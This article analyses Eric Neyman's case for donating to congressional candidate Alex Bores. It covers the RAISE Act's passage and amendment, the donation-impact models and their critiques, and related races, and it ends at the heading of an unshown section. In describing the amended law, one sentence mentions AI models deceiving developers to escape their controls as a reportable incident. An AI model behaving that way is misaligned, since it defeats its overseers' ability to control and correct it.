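# Eric Neyman's case for donating to Alex Bores

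## What did the post ask for, and what is the RAISE Act?

On 20 October 2025 Eric Neyman, a theoretical computer scientist who works on AI safety, published "Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act" on his blog and on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong's readers have discussed the dangers of advanced AI for many years, and the EA Forum is the message board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, announced his campaign for the US House of Representatives the same day. Neyman described the campaign as one of the best opportunities he had seen for reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, after AI-industry political groups spent heavily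 against him.

Neyman planned to give $7,000, the legal maximum, and suggested that readers who could afford it do the same, preferably that day. Campaigns often announce their first-day total in a press release, and a large total helps a candidate win endorsements. He asked donors to use a particular link so the campaign would know the money came from people who care about AI safety. He also apologised for the rush, advised anyone who could not judge the case in a day to wait, and warned that donations are public and might hurt a donor's chances of getting a federal job.

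Bores raised $1.2 million that day. According to *The AI midterms have already begun*, an edition of Transformer's weekly AI newsletter, this appears to be the most any House candidate has raised so quickly, and donors who care about AI safety may be part of the reason.

### The candidate, the district and the rules on giving

Bores is a former software engineer with a master's degree in computer science. According to Neyman, he is the first New York state legislator with any degree in the subject. He worked for a few years at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and says he left over its work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Neyman disapproves of much of what Palantir does, but he had only a minor reservation about Bores's time there because, as far as he knew, Bores had not worked on the projects Neyman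 objected to. Bores represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly. He made AI safety his first priority after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024.

Bores was running for New York's 12th congressional district, which includes parts of Manhattan's East and West Sides and Roosevelt Island. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring after 34 years in Congress and had endorsed another candidate, Micah Lasher, as the interviewers noted in the New York Editorial Board's *Alex Bores on Housing, AI Regulation, and His Campaign for Congress* (2026). The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the party's June primary can count on winning in November, which made the primary the contest that mattered for donors.

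US citizens and permanent residents may give to a candidate for Congress, and in this election each could give up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. These donations, known as hard money, go to the campaign, which decides how to spend them. A super PAC is a separate committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate. The limit on donations helps explain why Neyman addressed a whole readership. One rich supporter can fund a super PAC alone, but raising $1.2 million in hard money takes at least 170 people, even if they all give the maximum.

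Neyman thought the second $3,500, for the general election, was worth giving even though the seat is safe. It would increase the early fundraising totals that endorsers look at, and members of Congress who raise more tend to get better committee assignments. If Bores lost the primary, the donor would get that $3,500 back.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education. Bores sponsored the bill in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate. Both chambers passed it on 12 June 2025. Open States's legislative history shows that the Assembly replaced Bores's A6453-B with Gounardes's identical bill before the vote.

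The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to "large developers", which it defined as people or companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model also counted as frontier models if that training cost more than $5 million. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

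Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and carry out a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division within 72 hours. It could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

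Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or the model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. When another person caused the harm, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm.

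The release ban was the strongest part of the bill because it could keep a finished product off the market, while the other duties concerned planning, safeguards and disclosure. It was also the vaguest, since the bill did not define "unreasonable risk." To enforce it, the attorney general would have had to persuade a court, which could have imposed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or issued an injunction.

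The sponsors had already made concessions by then. The New York State Senate's 3 June print of the bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Neither provision was in the 9 June print, which passed. Neyman acknowledged the bill's limits, quoting the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had judged it insufficient on its own but an important improvement.

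### Getting it to a vote

A bill with majority support can still fail in Albany because the Senate majority leader and the Assembly speaker choose which bills reach the floor. According to Neyman, technology companies were spending large sums to defeat the RAISE Act, with an implied threat to spend against legislators who helped it, and this would ordinarily have been enough to stop it. Bores had earned goodwill with the leadership as an unusually productive member, and he used it to advance the bill. Neyman also praised his command of detail under hostile questioning on the Assembly floor.

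This account is hard to check because it comes from an admirer and describes private bargaining. Other sources do confirm that the bill faced opposition. Bloomberg Law's *New York Legislature Approves Sweeping AI Safety Measure* (2025) reported that both chambers passed it despite industry resistance, and the sponsors' own announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), put the lobbying against them in the millions of dollars.

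The sponsors said the industry's objections were that rules like these are bad for business and that developers cannot follow them. In their joint reply that August, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), they argued that the rules were hardly impossible to follow, since Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had just agreed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. Bores also addressed the suggestion that companies might withhold their models from New York, saying he could imagine them doing so out of political pettiness but saw no economic reason for it.

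The European example is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, but a weaker answer to the complaint that prevailed, which was that the bill was imprecise.

### What the governor signed

Neyman had warned in a footnote that the governor, Kathy Hochul, might get the bill weakened before signing it, and she did. New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment, in its next session. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with the wording of a weaker California law, and legislators then bargained some stronger measures back in. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, in which she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". CIO Dive reported that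 she publicly called the result "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety".

She signed the June text on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Alston & Bird had calculated that the June text would take effect on 19 March, so the original RAISE Act may formally have been in force for eight days before she signed the amendment.

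The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the entire June article and replaces it with a new one.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; fullest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
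| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |

The final law does not include the release ban. Instead, it requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to comply with that framework. A company that promised in its framework not to release a model above some level of danger would break the law by releasing one. But the company sets that level itself, and the law contains no minimum.

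The deadline is still 72 hours, but it now applies to fewer events. Under the June text, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was reportable if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, it is reportable only if it has led to death or bodily injury. The amended law also adds one category of reportable event. Developers must report a model that deceives them in order to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

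The June text would have covered a company that spent $200 million on training and sold almost nothing. Under the revenue test, that company is not a large developer. It now has to publish basic facts about its models, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report incidents, but the attorney general can seek fines under the act only from large developers. For them, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

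The amended law also contains duties that the June text lacked. Large developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because companies often run their strongest models in-house before anyone else sees them. Large developers must also register, disclose their major owners and pay for oversight. The new office may write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) described this power as broad, but the statute's examples all concern reporting and publication, so rulemaking is unlikely to restore a release ban.

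### California's two bills

The RAISE Act at first resembled California's SB 1047, but it ended up closer to a different California bill. SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, contained a similar ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that strict rules would apply to even "the most basic functions" of large systems, News From The States reported.

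Wiener followed with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, three weeks before Neyman's post. It has no release ban. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, a duty that New York copied. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* pointed out that New York's final definitions of who must comply match California's. New York sets a shorter deadline than the 15 days California allows for an ordinary incident report, and it adds registration and an office with power to make rules. Unlike the New York act, SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies.

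SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so a large developer that complies with it has already done much of what New York requires. Bores and Gounardes therefore added less to American AI law than a reader of the June text would expect. Their additions are faster reports, a register of large developers, an office that can write further rules, and a second state able to sue.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

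The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by that date. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James was still hiring for the unit that month, and the state's AI oversight office had made its first full-time hire only in September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

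Some in Albany want to go further. In May, Gounardes introduced a bill that would restore part of what the amendment took out. It would make the new office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. In September, Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", an idea close to the shutdown rule in SB 1047.

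On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the act, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Only a court or an act of Congress can overturn a state statute, so the order cannot do so by itself.

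In June 2026, two members of Congress, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that its negotiators also wanted to place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models would go beyond the release ban New York gave up, because officials could stop a model themselves.

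## How did Neyman estimate what a donation would do to Bores's chances?

Neyman estimated separately how much a donation would raise Bores's chances of winning and how much good a win would do. He thought he could estimate the first much more precisely because it was a fairly ordinary statistical problem. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated that $85,000 in donations on launch day would raise it by one percentage point. For donations later in 2025, he estimated that the same increase would cost $105,000.

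These prices apply only to marginal donations. Neyman did not claim that $8.5 million would make Bores certain to win.

### The chance of a narrow loss

A few extra votes change the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost very narrowly, so Neyman first estimated how likely Bores was to lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes.

He counted three main candidates in October 2025: Bores, Micah Lasher and Erik Bottcher, a member of the New York City Council. He expected Lasher to get about 35% of the vote, Bores 25% and Bottcher 15%, with the rest scattered, but he was very unsure of this. His first model was deliberately crude. He supposed that the winner's lead over the runner-up was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance of a lead under one point was 1/30. In a race that close, he gave Bores a 2/3 chance of being one of the top two, and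 then an even chance of being the one who lost:

1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

He then tried a slightly better model that used a Dirichlet distribution, which draws random sets of vote shares that always add up to 100%. He set each candidate's average share to his own guess and allowed results to vary widely around those averages, with a standard deviation of about 13 points for Bores's share. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45% of the simulated elections. Neyman adopted this figure, which changed little when he tried other reasonable settings.

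Neyman expected about 90,000 people to vote, so 1,000 votes would be about 1.1% of the total. The chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes was therefore about 1.6%, which means it would take roughly 625 extra votes to raise his chance of winning by one percentage point.

Neyman also considered what would happen if another prominent candidate entered the race, such as John F. Kennedy's grandson Jack Schlossberg, who later did. A larger field makes a narrow finish more likely, but it also makes Bores less likely to be in the top two. Neyman thought the two effects roughly cancelled out.

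### The price of a vote

Neyman's usual rule of thumb is that in a primary with little media coverage, a campaign can gain one vote by spending an extra $100 on advertisements and flyers. He tripled this to $300 for Bores. A quick search suggested that television advertisements cost ten times as much in New York as elsewhere, but he only doubled his figure for this because a campaign can switch to other kinds of advertising. He attributed the rest of the increase to funding. The district is one of the richest in the country, so he expected the campaign to be well funded, and a campaign's third million dollars does less than its first.

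At $300 a vote, 1,000 votes cost $300,000 and add 1.6 points to Bores's chances, so one point costs about $190,000.

Neyman admitted that he had no good source for the original $100. He based it on his sense of how much campaigns spend and gain, and on numbers that experts mention casually. The final answer is directly proportional to this figure, so if a vote really cost $900, the launch-day price of a point would be about $255,000.

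### Why early money was worth more

The $190,000 figure covers only what a campaign can buy with a donation. Neyman thought early money also had signalling value. Voters in a primary cannot choose by party, so they look to endorsements from politicians and unions they trust. These endorsers prefer candidates who might win, partly because they want good relations with the eventual member of Congress. A large early fundraising total shows them that a candidate is serious, and it may deter possible rivals from running.

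Political operatives had told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He chose the low end because operatives have an incentive to tell donors that the need is urgent. He used a multiplier of 2 for money given before the end of 2025, and 2.5 for launch-day money because of the press release about first-day fundraising. Bottcher had raised $683,000 on his first day, a state record that brought him good headlines, and Neyman wanted Bores to beat it by a wide margin. Dividing $190,000 by these multipliers gives about $75,000 for launch-day money and $95,000 for other money given before the end of 2025.

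At this step the post gives the starting figure as $210,000, but it should be $190,000, since only that figure produces the two results that follow. The error may have come from doing the steps in a different order, because the adjustment for super PAC spending, described below, raises $190,000 to about $210,000.

A single multiplier is a simplification. The dollars that took Bores past Bottcher's record were presumably worth more as a signal than those that took him from $1.1 million to $1.2 million. Timing also mattered, because campaigns close their books for public reports at the end of each quarter. In December, Neyman told donors that money given after the 31st would be little more than half as effective, since nobody would see January's donations until April.

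Signalling also explains why Neyman advised giving the second $3,500, for the general election. He thought there was an 80% chance that the donor would get it back, so the expected loss was only $700, and its signalling value was the same either way. By his multipliers, signalling made up 50% to 60% of the value of an early donation, so the second $3,500 did more than twice as much good per dollar of expected loss as the first. The advice holds even if signalling is only 30% of the value, but it assumes that endorsers look at the headline total and ignore how much of it the campaign can spend in the primary.

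### The super PAC adjustment

Neyman's last step allowed for the chance that donations to Bores would provoke his opponents. Leading the Future, the super PAC network funded by AI executives and investors, already existed, and Neyman thought it was 80% likely to oppose Bores even if Bores raised very little. If the network was going to get involved anyway, he guessed that an extra $1 million for Bores on launch day would lead it to spend another $300,000. He also estimated a 5% chance that the extra money would draw the network into a race it would otherwise have ignored, in which case it would spend about $2 million. He based the $2 million on the 2024 record of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC.

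Neyman valued a super PAC's dollar at a quarter of an early donor's, because it has less signalling value and the super PAC cannot coordinate with a campaign. The two possibilities reduce the value of a donation by 6% and 2.5%. He rounded the total up to 10%, which raised the price of a point to $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 afterwards.

By April 2026 the network had already spent about $2.5 million on attack ads, and it later spent much more. The 10% adjustment may still have been large enough, because it depends on how much of the spending the donations caused, and Leading the Future had its own reasons to make an example of Bores.

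### An independent replication

Neyman thought there was about a 50% chance that the true launch-day price was between $40,000 and $170,000. Michael Dickens (2025) checked the calculation in a November 2025 forum post, *Epistemic Spot Check*, by rebuilding the model in Squiggle, a programming language for estimates in which each input can be a range. The structure and most of the inputs seemed very reasonable to Dickens, but the resulting 50% interval was much wider, from $36,000 to $380,000. That interval applies to money given after launch day, for which Dickens inferred that Neyman's own interval would be about $49,000 to $210,000. The low ends are close, but Dickens allowed for a much higher price at the high end.

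Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. In a 15-minute search, Dickens found one study that estimated it at $145, but the data came from general elections between 1990 and 2000. An experiment with campaign mail found one changed vote for every 12 households, which implies a cost so low that Dickens doubted it. Dickens kept $300 as a central guess but used a range whose upper quartile was ten times its lower quartile. Dickens thought another five to ten hours of research could narrow the range.

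The multiplier for early money and the discount for provoked spending were next in importance, and Dickens called both "completely made up". Dickens suspected that the 10% discount was too low but had no evidence for a better number.

The replication is good evidence that Neyman's arithmetic was sound and that he was overconfident. It is weaker evidence about whether the $85,000 figure was accurate, because Dickens took most of the central values from Neyman.

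### What research on campaigns has found

Political scientists have tested persuasion with field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters and leaves the others alone. Researchers then compare how the two groups intend to vote or did vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. Most voters already know which party they prefer by then, and a leaflet or a conversation rarely changes that.

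Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can have meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. This supports Neyman's decision to use a much lower price per vote than he would have for a general election. A commenter on his post guessed that a vote in a close general election costs about $2,500 in television advertisements.

However, the experiments do not establish whether a vote in Manhattan costs $100 or $1,000. Most of the evidence concerns mail, phone calls and canvassing, with less on television and online advertising, where Neyman expected extra money to go. Kalla and Broockman also found that persuasion long before a general election wears off by election day, and they thought the same might happen in primaries. Campaigns therefore have a reason to advertise late, but donors do not need to wait, because a campaign can save October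 donations until June.

Some evidence suggests that donations also have signalling value. The political scientist Adam Bonica found in 2017 that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins contested primaries. Candidates who fall behind early often drop out, and those who raise more attract support from professional party organisations. But donors also prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so the correlation probably overstates the money's effect.

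### The check against Kalshi

A month after the launch, a forum user compared Neyman's estimated cost per percentage point with the odds on Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Bores's contract implied a 10.5% chance of winning the nomination. Dividing the $1.2 million Bores had raised by those 10.5 points gave roughly $120,000 per point, which is inside Neyman's 50% interval. The user called the estimate very rough and optimistic.

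The division is too weak to count as support. It credits Bores's entire chance of winning to donations, but a sitting Assembly member with union allies and a record of passing bills would have had some chance without them. It also measures the average effect of all the money, while Neyman was estimating the effect of a small additional amount.

The price's movement does not help much either. It stood at 8% before the fundraising news, jumped to 44%, fell to 6% the next day and then settled near 10.5%. Crediting donations with only the rise from 8% to 10.5% would give $480,000 per point, but Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores during the same month, which may have held the price down. People had also traded only $48,000 of these contracts in total. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) used more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts to show that cheap ones win far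 less often than buyers need to break even, so Bores's real chances in November may have been lower than the market price implied.

### The April 2026 revision

Two months before the primary, Neyman returned to the question in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, in line with prediction markets, but estimated that a $3,500 donation would win Bores only about five votes and raise his chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

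A commenter noticed that this was far below the October estimate. At $85,000 a point, $3,500 would have bought just over 0.04 points. Neyman then expanded a footnote to explain the three changes behind the drop:

- Donations no longer helped Bores show strength to endorsers, so he divided by 2.5.
- The race had stayed close, which made a margin under 1,000 votes more likely, so he multiplied by about 1.5.
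- Bores and outside groups had both brought more money into the race than he expected, so each extra dollar did less. He had also become slightly more doubtful about campaign spending in general. For these reasons he divided by about 2.5 again.

Applying all three to October's 0.041 points gives 0.01 points. The number of votes that $3,500 would buy through advertising alone also fell, from about 12 in October, at $300 each, to five by April, at $700 each.

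Neyman had predicted the loss of signalling value from the start, so only the other two changes were new to him. If he had known about both in October, his launch-day price would have been about $140,000 a point, near the top of his original 50% interval.

By April, most of the reason for giving the second $3,500 was gone. Neyman wrote that there would be no more fundraising reports before the primary. Candidates did file one more, covering the period up to 3 June, but by then endorsers had little time to act on it.

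### "Gears for political races"

Tom Smith, a volunteer on the Bores campaign, also estimated the effect of donations shortly before the primary. *Gears for political races* (2026) says a $3,500 donation was worth about 25 votes on launch day and about four by the time Smith was writing. Neyman's October model gives about 26 for launch day, once signalling and the super PAC adjustment are included. Smith may well have relied on Neyman's figures, given how close the two estimates are, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

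Smith differed more on how much extra votes would help Bores. With polls showing a tight race, Smith thought 250 extra votes would raise his chances by one percentage point. The table below compares the estimates, including some entries calculated from the authors' other figures.

| | Neyman, launch day, October 2025 | Neyman, April 2026 | Smith, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from $3,500 | 12 from advertising, or 26 with signalling | 5 | 4 |
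| Votes needed for one point of win probability | 625 | About 420 | 250 |
| Points from $3,500 | 0.04 | Slightly over 0.01 | 0.016 |
| Price of one point | $85,000 | $300,000 to $350,000 | About $220,000 |

Smith argued that close races are common enough to matter, calculating that about 2% of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer. Under Neyman's crude model, the chance of a margin that small in Bores's district is less than 0.4%. Turnout probably explains part of the difference, because 100 votes is a much larger share of a small primary than of one with 90,000 voters.

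Smith also compared donating with canvassing. According to the discussion under the post, an average canvasser in the district had about three meaningful conversations an hour, each worth roughly a tenth of a vote. Smith thought a good canvasser could gain a third of a vote an hour, which makes a late $3,500 donation worth about 12 hours of good canvassing. Neyman's guess in April was less optimistic, at five to ten hours per vote. These numbers come from volunteers' impressions of their own conversations. Canvassers asked on the spot claimed about one vote an hour, which Smith discounted heavily, but no experiment supports the discount.

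Smith used the 2026 Democratic primary for the US Senate in Iowa as evidence of the effect of advertising. Zach Wahls led Josh Turek by about 15 points in the polls. A super PAC then spent about $10 million supporting Turek, who won by about 25 points. Smith calculated that the spending had shifted the margin by about 75,000 votes, at roughly $130 per vote, and raised the estimate to $200 to allow for other causes of the shift. Advertising costs more in Manhattan, so $200 per vote in Iowa would fit well with Neyman's original figure of $300.

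The inference is weak, because nobody knows how Turek would have done without the advertisements. Even the $200 figure requires the advertisements to have caused about two thirds of a 40-point swing, and Smith chose the race because the swing was so dramatic. A 2022 House primary in Oregon would suggest the opposite conclusion. Outside groups spent more than $12 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a candidate with ties to effective altruism, and $1.7 million supporting Andrea Salinas, but Salinas won about twice as many votes as Flynn.

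## Why did he think the seat was worth the money, and who disagreed?

Paying $85,000 to raise Bores's chances by one percentage point makes sense only if his winning would do a great deal of good. Neyman estimated that a win would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 5,000, and he thought this figure mattered as much as the cost of a percentage point.

### What a win could achieve

Some of the benefit would come from spending bills. Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion every year, and individual representatives can often steer a tiny fraction of it. Neyman thought a member who put AI safety first could plausibly secure $1 billion for the field. He expected Bores to bring in about $50 million a year on average for technical research, equivalent to a 5% chance each year of securing $1 billion.

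Bores could also work on AI legislation. Neyman thought Bores might be the only member of Congress who both put AI safety first and knew the subject well. He could add safety provisions to a broad AI bill, or focus a vague safety bill on catastrophic risks. Neyman did not think a major AI safety law could pass in 2025, but he thought this could easily change if people became more frightened of AI or a new president took office in 2029. Bores could then sponsor a bill.

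House members sometimes move on to more powerful jobs. Neyman estimated that if Bores won, he would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of joining the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. A commerce secretary, for example, could considerably influence an administration's AI policy.

Finally, a win despite the AI industry's spending might embolden other legislators by showing them that they could sponsor such bills and still win elections. Neyman gave this benefit more weight as the campaign went on. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he wrote that friends in Washington had heard of advisers warning members of Congress against taking pro-safety positions, for fear of the industry's super PAC. He thought legislators would be wrong to read much into one close race but expected them to do so. He also thought the publicity had made Bores more likely to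 lead House Democrats on AI and to reach higher office.

### The estimate of 1 in 5,000

Neyman multiplied four numbers:

- **5%:** the difference in existential risk between a US government that makes generally wise decisions about AI and one that makes generally unwise ones.
- **10%:** the share of the government's influence that belongs to Congress.
- **2%:** how much better Bores would make Congress on AI.
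- **2:** a multiplier, because he thought about half the benefit would come from outside Congress, for example if Bores joined the cabinet.

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

All four are judgements unsupported by data. Neyman acknowledged that the result depended on his views about AI, and he showed the steps so that readers could substitute their own numbers.

The 2% is the hardest to interpret. For the multiplication to work, it has to mean that Bores would move Congress 2% of the way from generally unwise to generally wise. Congress has 535 voting members, so if they all had equal influence, each would account for about 0.2% of that distance. Neyman was therefore assuming that Bores would have about ten times an average member's influence on AI. A recognised specialist might have that much, but a new member starts with no seniority.

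The multiplier also implies that higher office is worth much more than the House seat. The chances Neyman gave Bores of getting the four jobs add up to about 10%, so if those jobs account for half the benefit, holding one must be worth about ten times as much as holding the seat. That is believable for a cabinet secretary with authority over AI, but less so for a governor. Neyman cited no data on the careers of past House members, which could be used to test his probabilities.

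Dickens's replication, *Epistemic Spot Check*, covered only the chance of winning the election. Dickens called the cost of preventing extinction "much harder to estimate", because it requires modeling how a representative changes legislation and how much that legislation reduces the risk.

One commenter combined Neyman's two estimates. At $85,000 to $105,000 a point, 100 points cost $8.5 million to $10.5 million, so reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points costs $4 million to $5 million. The commenter had seen $100 million used as the bar for a good bet. By that standard, a donation would have been worthwhile even if Neyman had overestimated the value of the seat twentyfold. This is a wide margin, but Neyman multiplied four numbers to get his estimate, and if each was slightly more than double its correct value, the result would be twenty times too high.

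Based on the same figures, Neyman thought a donation compared very well with giving outside AI safety, even for people who give no weight to future generations. He estimated that donating $7,000 on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by 0.07 percentage points, which would reduce existential risk by about 1 in 7 million. If the risk is human extinction, that would save an expected 1,100 or so of the 8 billion people now alive, at about $6 each.

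### Compared with other ways to give

Neyman thought donating to Bores was a much better use of money than funding any technical safety research he knew of. He argued that billionaires were already funding the best research, and that Bores might direct far more public money to the field. He expected government grants to be less well chosen than existing donors' grants, but still fairly good.

For policy work, Neyman compared the donations with funding programmes that train people for government jobs in AI. His "admittedly wild guess" was that $500,000 to $1 million could create one career that would not otherwise have happened, so the $8.5 million would pay for about ten. He thought ten such careers were probably worth substantially less than having Bores in Congress, though the difference might be less than tenfold.

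Neyman rated donating to Bores two to three times as good as the next-best political opportunity, building relationships with existing members of Congress. Most of the other political options were too sensitive for him to describe, so readers had to take this ranking on trust.

In December 2025, Neyman went further, writing that donations to Bores that month were about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risks. For donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover, he put the figure at about 10. He gave no calculation for either number, but he explained why they differed.

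Neyman thinks there is a 75% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, but only a 20% chance that the future then goes extremely well. He also thinks extremely good futures contain most of the value at stake. On his numbers, the chance of reaching one is 75% × 20%, or 15%. Raising the first probability by one point adds 0.2 points to that chance, while raising the second by one point adds 0.75. He thought Bores's competence and integrity would be especially useful for raising the second.

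### Scott Wiener's campaign

Two days after Bores's launch, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, announced a run for Congress in San Francisco. That day Neyman published *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025), in which he rated launch-day donations to Wiener 75% as good as those to Bores.

The main reason for the lower rating was Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who held the seat and had not said whether she would retire. Neyman thought there was a 60% chance that she would. He gave Wiener a 45% chance of winning if she retired and 10% if she ran, or about 30% in total. He also thought Wiener might put housing before AI safety in Congress, but was about 1.5 times as likely as Bores to reach higher office. Overall, he valued a Wiener win at 87.5% of a Bores win.

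Of the 75%, 58 points came from improving Wiener's chances against the other candidates. Another 6 came from the possibility that a strong fundraising total would persuade Pelosi to retire. The last 11 came from showing Wiener that AI safety supporters would stand by him after his damaging fight over SB 1047. Neyman later added that he had forgotten to count what Wiener could do in the state Senate if he lost, but guessed that another omission almost cancelled this out.

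Pelosi did retire, and Neyman still ranked Wiener second only to Bores. The top two candidates in the June primary advance regardless of party. With 56% of the vote counted, Wiener led Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, by 41.3% to 28.6%. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman gave Wiener about a 75% chance of winning in November.

Wiener beat Chan, who conceded on 4 November, the day after the election (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Chan had Pelosi's endorsement (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Readers who followed both of Neyman's recommendations therefore helped elect one of the two legislators, though Wiener was already a strong fundraiser and might well have won without them.

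### Objections to Bores and to the recommendation

One commenter on Neyman's post thought humanity's best hope was for governments to ban frontier AI development until someone worked out how to make it safe, and worried that Bores might oppose a ban. In a social media thread about SB 53, Bores had written of the need to "win the AI race" and called safety "the pro-innovation position". The commenter thought Bores could be worse than the average Democrat, who might accept a ban if public opinion moved that way, because a committed supporter of innovation might still resist it.

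The commenter also doubted the slogan's logic, arguing that companies would choose safety without regulation if it were the most profitable course. Another reader replied that competition can push each company to take risks that could ruin the whole industry. The Chernobyl disaster, for example, badly hurt innovation in nuclear power. Companies may also welcome a rule that binds all of them when none wants to bear the cost alone.

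This is a good defence of the slogan, but it does not settle whether Bores would have supported a ban. The commenter admitted that politicians often have to say such things and that this was the only worrying thread they had found. The disagreement matters most to people who think moderate rules cannot prevent a catastrophe. They would reject Neyman's assumption that Bores would improve Congress by 2%, and might even think he would make it worse.

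Another reader pointed out that Neyman had publicly recommended two campaigns and never said whether they had since raised enough. The reader thought it would be better, though not obligatory, for someone who makes such a recommendation to announce when a campaign no longer needs more money. Neyman replied that Bores and Wiener were still his first and second choices.

In April 2026 he published his update and edited the original post to cut the suggested donation from $7,000 to $3,500. By then his estimate of the cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point had risen to at least $300,000. At his original estimate of a win's value, that comes to about $15 million or more for each 0.01-point reduction in existential risk, still well below the commenter's $100 million bar. The recommendation therefore still held at the higher cost, but only for people who accepted his estimate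 of what the seat was worth.

### The precedent of Carrick Flynn

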